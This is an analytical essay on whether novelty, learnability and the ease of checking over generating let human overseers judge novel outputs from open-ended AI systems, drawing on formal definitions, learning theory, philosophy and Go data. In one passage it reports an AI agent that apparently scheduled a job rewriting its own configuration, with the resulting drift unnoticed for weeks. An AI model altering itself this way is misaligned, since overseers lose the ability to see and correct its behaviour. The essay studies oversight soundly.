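# Learnability and the gap between checking and finding as grounds for overseeing novel AI outputs

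## The question and the argument behind it

Open-ended AI systems keep producing new things, such as aircraft designs, proofs, programs or scientific results, with no fixed end point, and later items go beyond earlier ones. An artifact is anything such a system produces that someone may have to judge. The idea of open-endedness comes from the study of artificial life and biological evolution, and researchers used the term loosely for decades. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a general definition in which a system is open-ended for a given observer when its sequence of artifacts is both novel and learnable to that observer.

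People who supervise AI increasingly have to approve or reject things they could not have made themselves. The second condition makes an open-ended system, by definition, one that people can learn from, so perhaps they can also learn to tell its good artifacts from its bad ones. It also seems to help that checking finished work is often easier than doing it. The question is whether these two facts together guarantee that supervisors can eventually judge whatever such a system makes.

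Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition with a system that designs aircraft while three observers watch. The designs are new to a mouse, which cannot grasp the principles behind them. They are also new to a student of aerospace engineering, who can study them and learn. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace can understand every design but may find nothing new in any of them. The system is open-ended only for the student, so whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer.

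An observer, in this sense, is any person, institution or other program that tries to predict the artifacts from those seen so far. An overseer is the person or body that must decide whether an artifact may be used, and can prevent its use. The student is only an observer, while the aviation authority that has to decide whether one of these aircraft may carry passengers is an overseer. No overseer appears in the definition.

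Novelty means that for an observer who stops learning, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts makes any given later one easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. The work is novel to a student who knows Newtonian mechanics and reads no further, because that student will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and present-day particle physics harder still. The work is also learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict what is in the current one. The two conditions are compatible because only novelty assumes that the observer has stopped learning. Both conditions concern prediction, which is not the purpose of an overseer.

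Some definitions of open-endedness leave learnability out. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They call an environment open-ended if an agent in it can keep improving only by continually acquiring useful information about it. This definition doesn't include an outside observer, so an environment could meet it even if nobody watching could follow what the agent was doing. Any reassurance from learnability therefore applies only to systems that are open-ended in the sense of Hughes and colleagues.

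### Why novelty troubles an overseer

People often approve something because it resembles what they have already checked. An authority that has examined many aircraft of a familiar type has some reason to trust the next one. That reason is weaker for an AI system that produces novel outputs, because it will sooner or later produce something that its past outputs did not prepare anyone for.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They suppose that an observer estimates the harm an artifact will do and accepts it if the estimate falls below a threshold. Certification fails over time if one artifact passes given what the observer knows now, but a later one, assessed with the same knowledge, does not. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Some of these may be benign and others may make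 a dangerous biological agent possible, and it is hard to foresee at the start which the system will reach. They conclude that safety should be reassessed as the artifacts arrive, because a single test before release cannot settle it.

This is a real problem, though the definition alone does not prove that it will occur. Novel artifacts are harder to predict, but a surprising artifact may be harmless. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values. They write that a failure of alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because the definition contains no notion of human values. For the same reason, nobody can derive safety from learnability alone.

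### Two grounds for hope

One reason for optimism is that an overseer can keep learning, whereas novelty describes what happens to an observer who stops. An aviation authority, for example, can study new designs as they arrive. If the system is learnable for the authority, each batch it studies makes any later one less surprising.

The other reason is the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, lists it among five sources of optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He calls it a very general principle and thinks it holds for alignment research too.

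Factoring is a clear example of a problem whose answer is harder to find than to check. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. He knew he could try every possible divisor up to about 90, the square root of 8,051. But he suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The trick is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Someone who doesn't see this and tries the prime numbers in order will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97, which is 8,300 − 249, or 8,051.

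Generation is producing an artifact that meets a criterion, and verification is checking a given artifact against a stated criterion. The verification–generation gap is the difference in the effort or ability they take. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, defines this gap exactly. Pomerance observes that when a factoring method produces a factor, anyone can easily check it, so the method is usable without a proof that it works in general. This matters a good deal for oversight because someone who checks a factorization by multiplying 83 by 97 need not know how the factors were found or trust whoever found them.

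The example is also unusually easy to check because it comes with a complete criterion, that the two numbers multiply to 8,051. Judging is broader than verification. It means deciding whether an artifact is acceptable overall, including in respects that no stated criterion covers. Even factoring can require this kind of judgment. Some cryptographic systems depend on the supposed difficulty of factoring large numbers quickly, so a responsible body might want to keep some correct factorizations from circulating, and multiplying the factors together won't show which ones.

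### What the definition's authors say about safety

Hughes and colleagues argue that human observers need to understand at least partly why a new artifact matters in order to give informed oversight and direction. This gets harder as the artifacts become more complex. If people can no longer learn from the system, it may be unsafe, and it has also stopped being open-ended for them. They repeat the point in an appendix, writing that open-ended systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers.

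Hughes and colleagues propose a design requirement that any open-ended system people would want to build should be able to help human observers keep understanding it. They do not present this as a guarantee that open-ended systems will remain intelligible. A system that people can no longer follow stops counting as open-ended, but it can keep running. They describe solutions to this and the other safety problems on their list as "minimum specifications". They suggest two ways of meeting the requirement. One is interpretability, the attempt to explain how an AI system arrives at its behaviour, which they expect to take a formidable effort in each new domain with current methods. The other is to prefer designs that are easier to explain, or systems whose goal is to teach the people observing them. Both approaches were research proposals when they wrote.

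They also don't think that understanding would be enough. People who understand a system well enough to give informed feedback still have to steer it, and open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective for a designer to adjust. A full solution, they say, would also have to bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to the user's attention. They recommend that governments and other decision-makers be ready to adapt governance "rapidly and retrospectively", balancing the need to collect information against the risk of letting undesirable artifacts become entrenched. "Retrospectively" suggests that they expect some artifacts to be in use before anyone has finished assessing them.

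Hughes has since made the hopeful case more strongly. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) reports a talk that year in which he compared open-ended AI to children, whom societies raise within education, institutions and norms. On this reasoning, AI embedded in human culture may be safer than tools isolated in laboratories. The article cautions that this would need visibility, control and aligned incentives, and that none of these is certain today. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that children develop over many years, at a pace the adults around them can follow, and AI may not.

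Some developers want to change that pace. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the 2024 definition, has co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms. It has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, and had published no concrete technical results by then. Rocktäschel borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem the idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or use. Recursive wants to break through the barrier by automating the scientific method, starting with AI research. This would speed up the production of artifacts, but it may not speed up human learning about them, which the design requirement of Hughes and colleagues depends on.

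### The argument in four premises

The two grounds for hope can be turned into an argument:

1. Learnability: the overseer can learn the system's artifacts.
2. Judgment: learning the artifacts enables the overseer to judge them.
3. Checking: judging an artifact takes less ability than producing it.
4. Timing: the overseer has done the learning before the decision is due.

Therefore the overseer can judge each artifact in time to act.

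This argument is a reconstruction that combines an idea from Hughes and colleagues with one from an essay by Leike. Hughes and colleagues do not make the argument themselves, and Leike's essay is about alignment research. The reconstruction includes the steps someone would have to assume to rely on the two ideas for oversight.

The first premise is stronger than the definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended if some chosen observer can learn from it, but the premise requires that observer to be the overseer. If the engineering student can learn from the aircraft designs and the authority's inspectors cannot, the system is open-ended for the student and the premise is false.

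The second premise moves from the ability to predict artifacts to the ability to judge them, but learnability is only about predicting them better. An inspector who has seen five hundred designs may predict with some confidence that the next will have a very thin wing, and still have no idea whether the wing will crack after ten thousand flights. The study that improves the inspector's predictions may also teach the inspector about cracks, but that would be a further fact about aircraft and inspectors that doesn't follow from the definition of learnability.

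Strictly speaking, the first two premises are enough to show that the overseer can judge the artifacts at some point. The third makes the second believable when the system is much more able than the overseer. If judging a design took as much skill as producing it, an authority that could not have designed the aircraft could not assess it either, however long it studied. But the third premise is only that judging takes less ability than producing. If an aircraft is beyond any human engineer's ability to design, judging it may be far easier and still be beyond every human engineer.

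The fourth premise is the only one that includes a deadline. The argument needs it to support the strong conclusion that the overseer can judge each artifact in time to act. Without it, the argument supports at most the weak conclusion that the overseer can do so eventually. Hughes and colleagues say that their definition formalizes a remark by the open-endedness researcher Lisa Soros, that we will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". That is a fair description of the weak conclusion. For a mathematical proof, the weak conclusion may be all that anyone needs, since mathematicians can take ten years to check a proof that nobody relies on yet. For an aircraft already carrying passengers, the explanation may come after an accident.

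Deployment separates the two cases. It is the point from which an artifact has effects outside the place where it is examined. Sheth and colleagues give a small example involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on its users' files and accounts. One such agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting drift in its behaviour for two weeks. It seems the drift went unnoticed because nobody looked, since added instructions in a file are presumably not hard to read. Even so, the overseer could judge the change only after it had taken effect.

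An overseer who can actually stop an artifact can make the fourth premise true by withholding approval until the learning is done. If the weak conclusion holds, the strong one then follows, but the artifact is delayed. Sheth and colleagues think that this trade-off is unavoidable. They describe a trilemma in which speed, novelty and safety compete, so that improving any two makes the third worse. Their evidence is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. One product that grew quickly and was insecure does not establish a general law, and better tools for checking might improve safety without slowing anything down. But the case does show that there may be little waiting when nobody has the power or inclination to insist on it.

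## What the formal definition of learnability guarantees

The argument's first premise is that the overseer can learn the system's artifacts. The learnability condition in the definition of open-endedness supports this premise to an extent that depends on the exact formula.

### The two formulas

Hughes and colleagues number a system's artifacts in order of appearance. The observer has a statistical model, which predicts future artifacts from those seen so far, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. ℓ(t, T) is the loss on artifact T for an observer who has seen only the first t artifacts. E[...] is the expected value, or the average over anything random in the system. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The formula for novelty is:

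∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, for every point t at which the observer might stop learning, and for every artifact T still to come, there is a later artifact T′ on which the observer's expected loss is higher. For example, if the observer stops after the third artifact, some artifact after the tenth has a higher expected loss than the tenth. That later artifact could be the eleventh or the ten-thousandth, and easier ones may come in between. The losses don't have to grow without limit, since a sequence like 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 keeps rising and never reaches 1.

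The formula for learnability is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ between t and T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The definition requires that for every artifact T, every earlier point t, and every point t′ between the two, the observer has a lower expected loss on T after seeing t′ artifacts than after seeing t. For example, someone who has seen seven artifacts must be better at predicting the tenth, the hundredth and the millionth than when they had seen three. Each further artifact must therefore help the observer predict all the later ones.

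The learnability formula only compares two predictions of the same artifact, so it allows the loss on artifact 1,000 to be far higher than the loss on artifact 10, even for an observer who has studied every artifact in between.

### Two noisy televisions

Hughes and colleagues test each half of the definition on a television that shows random noise. The example comes from research on curiosity-driven AI agents, which earn a reward for encountering things they predicted badly. In theory, such an agent should find any source of randomness irresistible. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. They found that randomness can be a problem for such agents.

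The first television that Hughes and colleagues describe shows uniform noise. An observer can learn that every pattern is equally likely, but nothing more. Hughes and colleagues say that the system loses its novelty once the observer's model has settled, but by the formula it never had any, because every picture comes from the same distribution. An observer who stops learning at any point has the same expected loss on all later pictures. The novelty condition therefore excludes systems whose outputs are endlessly different but statistically alike. By similar reasoning, Hughes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that AI models trained on a fixed dataset were not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset.

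The second television has a remote control that periodically switches it to a new, arbitrary distribution. The observer may keep being surprised, but earlier distributions carry no information about the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't help, so the learnability condition excludes this system.

Many older definitions would have trouble ruling out the second television. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, reviewed the literature and found that the most classical definition of open-endedness was the perpetual production of novelty. They added that novelty makes sense only relative to some model of the system. Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, make novelty relative to an observer. They call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce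 something the observer regards as new. An observer who regards every new channel as new would have to call the second television open-ended. The learnability requirement excludes this case, but ruling out a television falls far short of ensuring that anyone can keep up with an AI system.

### Two observers who both keep improving

Learnability requires the loss to fall, but not at any minimum rate or to any particular level. Two hypothetical observers, neither of them from Hughes and colleagues, illustrate this. Nothing in these examples is random, so the expected loss equals the loss.

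The first observer's loss is T − t, and the second's is T(1 + 1/t). Both satisfy novelty, because the loss rises with T when t is fixed, and learnability, because the loss falls as t rises when T is fixed. An overseer would care most about the loss just before an artifact arrives, when the observer has seen every earlier one and t = T − 1.

| | Artifact 11 | Artifact 101 | Artifact 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
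| First observer, after seeing one artifact | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| First observer, just before arrival | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second observer, after seeing one artifact | 22 | 202 | 2,002 |
| Second observer, just before arrival | 12.1 | 102.01 | 1,002.001 |

Only the first observer keeps up. The second learns from every artifact but is still worse prepared for each new one than for the one before. Its loss on artifact T after studying t artifacts is T + T/t. Study shrinks only the T/t part, so no amount of it can halve the loss. Each additional artifact also reduces the loss by less. After ten artifacts, the second observer's loss on artifact 101 is 111.1, and studying the next ninety lowers it by only 9.09.

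The second observer is less contrived than it may look, because a television whose noise slowly gets louder would produce one much like it. Suppose each picture is a single level of brightness, equal to a fixed value that the observer doesn't know plus independent random noise, and that the noise on picture T has a variance (a measure of spread) of T. The observer predicts picture T by averaging the first t pictures, and the loss is the square of the error. The expected loss is T + 1/2 + 1/(2t). It rises with T and falls with t, so by the formulas this television is open-ended. Yet however many pictures the observer watches after the first, the expected loss on any later picture falls by less than 1/2.

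Hughes and colleagues recognize that randomness can cause problems, and write that taking the expected value solves them in principle, while subtracting an estimate of the noise from the loss may help in practice. For the louder television, the subtraction is necessary even in principle, because averaging evens out the random draws but the average loss still depends on the size of the noise. Once the noise is subtracted, all future pictures are equally hard to predict, and the television is no longer novel.

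Researchers can also measure how much an observer improves. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty it cannot. They reward an exploring agent for how much its prediction error falls, so watching noise earns it almost no reward. The learnability formula records only the direction of the change, so an improvement of a millionth counts as much as one of a half.

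Zhu and Van Roy go further and build a rate into their rival definition. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For each level of reward, they calculate the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. They call the environment open-ended only if some agent can earn rewards for which this amount grows in proportion to time. Most standard bandits don't meet this definition. With eight options, for instance, three bits are enough to identify any one of them, however long the agent plays. With an infinite supply of options whose payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, the amount grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy had to construct a bandit with infinitely many features to learn about to find one that meets the definition. Including a rate makes a definition much more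 demanding, but theirs still doesn't include an outside observer.

### The ceiling an overseer would need

An overseer who relies on prediction needs a stronger condition than learnability. There must be a fixed ceiling c such that, for every artifact T, the expected loss just before T arrives is at most c:

∃c, ∀T: E[ℓ(T − 1, T)] ≤ c

The order of the quantifiers matters because the ceiling must be set first and then hold for every artifact. The first observer meets this condition with a ceiling of 1, but the second fails it for any ceiling. For example, a ceiling of 100 holds up to artifact 98 and fails at artifact 99.

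The ceiling must also be low enough to be useful. Novelty and learnability depend only on the order of the losses, so replacing each loss L in these examples by L/(1 + L) preserves both. Every loss now lies between 0 and 1, so even the second observer has a ceiling of 1. That ceiling is useless because the second observer's loss just before arrival is about 0.92 for artifact 11 and 0.99 for artifact 101. The first observer's loss just before arrival is always 0.5, which would still be too high to be useful if it were the probability of misjudging whether a bridge design will stand.

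Learning theorists have studied ceilings of this kind. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) consider a learner that labels a stream of examples while the correct labelling rule keeps changing, as when a program must recognize faces as they age. Under a definition they adapt from earlier work, an algorithm tracks the rule if, from some point on, its chance of error on each new example never exceeds a fixed ε. Algorithms can do this if the rule changes slowly enough at each step. The tolerable change is proportional to ε² divided by a measure of how complex the possible rules are, so an error rate ten times lower requires a rule that changes a hundred times more slowly. For some common kinds of rule, no algorithm can track change much faster than that. Designs and proofs are far more complex than labels, but a ceiling on the loss presumably requires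 some limit on the pace of change there too, and the definition of open-endedness doesn't include one.

For safety, Sheth and colleagues limit estimated harm and also define an alignment loss, which is lower for artifacts that fit human values better. They certify an artifact as aligned if its expected alignment loss is at most ε. This threshold is a suitable form for a safety condition, but it applies to the observer's own estimate, so an observer who has learned too little to recognize an artifact's danger may certify it.

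### The probabilistic version and the compression version

Hughes and colleagues offer two variants of their definition. They describe their notion of learnability as "rather strict", and it is. If one confusing paper leaves a research student slightly worse, on average, at predicting a single future paper, the other laboratory's work is not learnable for that student. They suggest a weaker and more practical version:

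∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ between t and T: P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

Here P is a probability and δ is a small number. Further study may now fail to help, as long as the chance of this is below δ. If δ is 0.05 and an observer studies 1,000 more artifacts, on average nearly 50 of them could make the observer worse at predicting some later artifact, and the formula doesn't limit by how much. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether δ should be constant or depend on t, t′ and T.

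The probabilistic version is different from the original formula rather than weaker. Suppose further study raises the loss by 1 nine times out of ten and lowers it by 20 the remaining time. The loss falls by 1.1 on average, which satisfies the original formula, but the chance of a setback is 90%. The probabilistic version doesn't set a ceiling, because the second observer's loss is certain to fall at every step and so satisfies the condition for any δ.

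The other variant replaces prediction with compression. An observer who has seen t artifacts uses the patterns in them to encode artifact T as a string of bits. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning, there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string. It is learnable if a longer history always shortens the string for a given artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this is equivalent to the original definition under appropriate conditions.

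Taken literally, the compression version does set a minimum rate. A string's length is a whole number of bits, so if each new artifact shortens the string for artifact T, it must save at least one bit. This doesn't limit the final length. Suppose the string for artifact T has 2T − t bits after the observer has studied t artifacts. Each artifact studied saves exactly one bit on every later one, and both conditions hold. But just before arrival, the observer needs 12 bits for artifact 11 and 102 bits for artifact 101. The amount that is new in each artifact keeps growing, even if the observer has studied all the earlier ones.

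The compression may also lose some detail, but Hughes and colleagues do limit this loss by requiring that the observer can rebuild the artifact from its string with an error below a fixed ε. The observer already has the artifact when encoding it, though, so it can meet the limit by using a longer string. They also describe a version that doesn't depend on the choice of ε, in which each artifact has a curve showing the shortest string for every tolerated error. Novelty then means that later artifacts have higher curves, and learnability means that the curves fall as the history grows, again with no limit on where they end up.

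Using the length of a string to measure what there is to learn has another drawback, which is that length also counts random content. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate the content of data into a part that looks random to an observer with limited computing power and a part with structure that such an observer can learn and reuse. They call the learnable part epiplexity. A configuration file full of randomly generated access keys has plenty of random content and almost no epiplexity. Adding more keys makes the string longer, so the file becomes more novel by the compression version, although there is nothing more in it to understand. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure matters for a particular task.

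### What the loss leaves out

The observer chooses what the loss measures. Hughes and colleagues do this on purpose, because it lets them define what is interesting about an artifact as whatever the observer has decided is useful to learn. Their research student can ignore a paper's font and concentrate on its method. By the same freedom, an aircraft inspector whose loss covers only the shape of each new design could find the system perfectly learnable and know nothing about its fuel lines. (Whether better prediction brings better judgment, even with a well-chosen loss, is a separate question.)

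The definition requires the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Hughes and colleagues point out that an observer could otherwise discard the system's artifacts, make up others that were novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. The rule makes sense for a definition but is awkward for an overseer, because a novel system may create kinds of hazard that nobody had in mind when choosing the loss. If the five-hundredth aircraft runs on a new fuel, the overseer can adopt a new loss that takes the fuel into account, but a good record under the old loss is no evidence of learnability under the new one.

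A single number also doesn't show why a prediction went wrong. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes of prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the target may be random, the predictor may lack necessary information or be too simple for the task, or the learning process may have failed to find a good solution that exists. More examples are a straightforward fix only for the first. An overseer whose loss stays high therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether to keep studying or give up.

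A large gain in information is not necessarily useful. In one of Zhu and Van Roy's examples, an agent tries an option once and learns its exact payoff. Formally, the agent gains an infinite amount of information, because the payoff is a number with endless decimal places. But the agent is choosing from a finite list of options, and most of those decimals do not affect its choice.

The definition's most important omission for oversight is the examination of an artifact after it arrives. In ℓ(t, T), t is always smaller than T, so the observer predicts artifact T before seeing it. An overseer can also read the artifact, test it, take it apart and call in experts. This work affects learnability only indirectly, when studying artifact T makes later ones easier to predict. Soros's remark, which the definition is supposed to formalize, is about surprises that make sense "in retrospect", but the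 formula only measures how well the observer predicts artifacts before seeing them.

Learnability as defined is neither necessary nor sufficient for making sense of an artifact afterwards. For example, a system might factor large numbers chosen at random. Once an observer knows roughly what the factors look like, earlier answers give no further help in predicting the next one, so the system isn't learnable in the formal sense. Yet anyone can check each answer by multiplication. Conversely, an observer might get steadily better at predicting the general form of a system's next program and still be unable to work out what the program does after seeing it.

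An observer who learns from the artifacts also learns only about what the system has produced. Hughes and colleagues note that an open-ended system need not explore the whole of a problem. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. Other researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-training had evidently not prepared the programs for these strategies, so someone who learned only from the programs' usual play could easily have missed the weakness too.

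### Limits of time, memory and computing power

The formulas range over an endless sequence of artifacts, but every real observer eventually stops watching, so Hughes and colleagues allow for a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended for an observer if it is open-ended for all artifacts before τ, and infinitely open-ended if it remains so however long the horizon is. A finite list of numbers has a largest one, so with a finite horizon the loss always has some ceiling, and the height of that ceiling is what matters.

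Hughes and colleagues use the example of AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The artifacts are versions of the agent saved during training, and the observer is a person who tries to predict what each version can do. They give AdA a time horizon of about a month because they say novelty starts to plateau after that, due to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

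This figure is rough. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that AdA took about five weeks to train, one for a smaller teacher agent and four for AdA itself, and had still not converged. They also compared agents of different sizes and found that improvement had slowed for all of them. Slowing gains are consistent with an approaching plateau, but a month is also roughly how long the training lasted. The scores show how well the agent performed, and nobody measured how well a person could predict them.

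AdA's horizon comes from novelty running out. This is the less worrying way for open-endedness to end, because people who have understood the artifacts so far have nothing new left to understand. It is worse for an overseer if learnability runs out first, because the artifacts keep getting stranger after people have stopped learning from them.

Both endings appear in another example from Hughes and colleagues, a person who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles. In a narrow field such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader eventually understands every article and novelty ends. Across the whole encyclopedia, the reader's memory fills up before that happens. Articles build on one another, so at first each one helps with later ones. But a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, even after reading everything needed to follow it. Learnability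 then fails, because a longer history does not guarantee a better prediction.

Societies get around the limits of human memory partly by writing things down and by compressing knowledge into theories people can remember. Hughes and colleagues think the open-endedness of human technology depends on these practices. They also expect that a superhuman AI might have looser memory limits than people, and so might keep finding its own output learnable after people no longer could.

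Whether an observer can learn to predict a system also depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The digits follow a fixed rule, so anyone with the seed can predict all of them. Without the seed, no computation of feasible length can tell the output of a strong generator from true randomness, and watching more of the output does not help.

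This makes it hard to rely on Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. They mean observers whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. No aviation authority works like that, and agreement may come long after the authority has to decide.

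### A guarantee that holds only by definition

By definition, an overseer can learn from any system that is open-ended for that overseer. But the definition doesn't help the overseer tell which systems are open-ended.

When people can no longer learn from a system, it stops counting as open-ended for them, but nothing else about the system changes. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player, for whom AlphaZero's play at some point becomes too unusual to learn from. This doesn't slow AlphaZero's training. To stop the system or hold back its artifacts, an overseer has to notice the change and have the power to act on it.

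An overseer may have trouble telling whether learnability holds. Learnability is a claim about every artifact, including future ones, so no finite record can confirm it. An overseer who has learned from five hundred artifacts in a row may be unable to learn from the next. Even a failure is hard to recognize, because the formula concerns expected losses and the overseer sees only actual ones. Hughes and colleagues say that an observer could estimate the expected loss by averaging over identical copies of the system, but an overseer will usually have just one. A single bad prediction might be bad luck or the first sign that the overseer has fallen behind.

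A system can also count as open-ended for an observer that isn't a person. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, as when AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned by playing against itself. They also propose using language models to judge novelty and learnability, which would be far cheaper than asking people. With either method, a developer could truthfully report that a system was open-ended even if no person had been able to follow it for months, because the report would be about what the system or the language model could learn.

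The first premise is true only if the people responsible for a system can learn from it, fast enough to stay below some useful ceiling and for as long as it runs. None of this follows from the definition, so the premise needs evidence about people, such as the record of Go players who have studied AlphaGo's games.

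## Whether people can learn from systems stronger than themselves

Philosophers disagree about whether there is some point past which nobody could learn from a stronger system. Evidence about Go players can't settle this, because it can show only how much people have learned from one so far.

### Universal explainers and cognitive closure

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no such point. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply. If our brains only lack speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then part of the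 world is not explicable, and Deutsch considers that no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained, and guesses that every true AI would be one too. If he is right, a stronger AI could think faster than people, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, by contrast, argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that some theories are beyond human understanding. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to understanding that theory. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the idea of an electron, but electrons are still real and natural. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be an exception, and argues that we are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

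In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) expects genetic endowment to limit people's mental capacities as well as enable them, just as it lets them grow arms and legs but prevents them from growing wings. Rats can't be trained to run a maze based on prime numbers because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls the existence of such limits a truism and cites Deutsch's book as an example of how widely people reject it.

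McGinn and Chomsky assume, and Deutsch denies, that the human mind, like a rat's, has a fixed range of possible concepts. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, an AI system might produce an artifact that depends on a theory no person can grasp, so the learnability premise could fail for every human overseer.

Deutsch's dilemma seems to skip a step. Electrons have an explanation even though monkeys can't grasp it, so a limit on one kind of mind doesn't make the world inexplicable. Deutsch needs the further claim that humans, unlike monkeys, have made what he calls a jump to universality, and he concedes that we have little explanation of the abilities involved. But claims that some truths are beyond human understanding also have an uneven record. McGinn acknowledges that John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong. Even if people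 can't grasp some truths, an AI system may have limits that keep it from reaching them too.

Closure may also matter less to an overseer than to a philosopher. Chomsky points out that people can't navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with instruments. He also recalls that Isaac Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space. In Chomsky's telling, later physicists never made this conceivable and settled for intelligible theories, even if the world those theories described was not intelligible. An aviation authority could presumably manage with that lesser understanding, as engineers do when they calculate with gravity.

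An overseer who reaches a real limit of understanding might at least notice it. In McGinn's account, a mind can recognize a problem that it has no means of solving, so inspectors could see that they don't understand a design and refuse to approve it. But some designs may look ordinary to people who lack the concept needed to see what is wrong with them.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument supports only the weak conclusion, that the overseer can judge the artifacts eventually. He sets no time limit, and he allows that people may lack speed and memory, the two things that matter most when a decision is due. If a design would take fifty years to understand and the authority must rule on it within one year, it makes little difference that the inspectors are universal explainers.

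His remedy is to use computers, but a person can compute a result without understanding it. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* remarks that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Another argues that if a person needs pencil and paper to follow something, the understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together. If most of the understanding of an aircraft is in the authority's computer, the inspectors have to trust the computer. Hughes and colleagues hope for automated tools that can keep explaining an open-ended system as it develops, but they call this a sizeable challenge because such a tool would have to be a universal explainer too.

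### What professional Go players learned

Go offers the best long record of people learning from a stronger system. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played against one another between 1950 and 2021.

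They scored each move with KataGo, another superhuman program. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 60% chance of winning and the professional's gives 57%, the professional scores 97.

The quality of human play was comparatively flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016–17. The professionals also became more adventurous, and the first move in each game that produced a sequence with no precedent in the records began to come earlier. Before the superhuman programs, this move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09, because the unprecedented moves had improved by about 1.11 points and the others by about 0.60. These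 amounts are small for one move, but they can add up over the thirty moves each player makes in the part of the game that Shin and colleagues studied.

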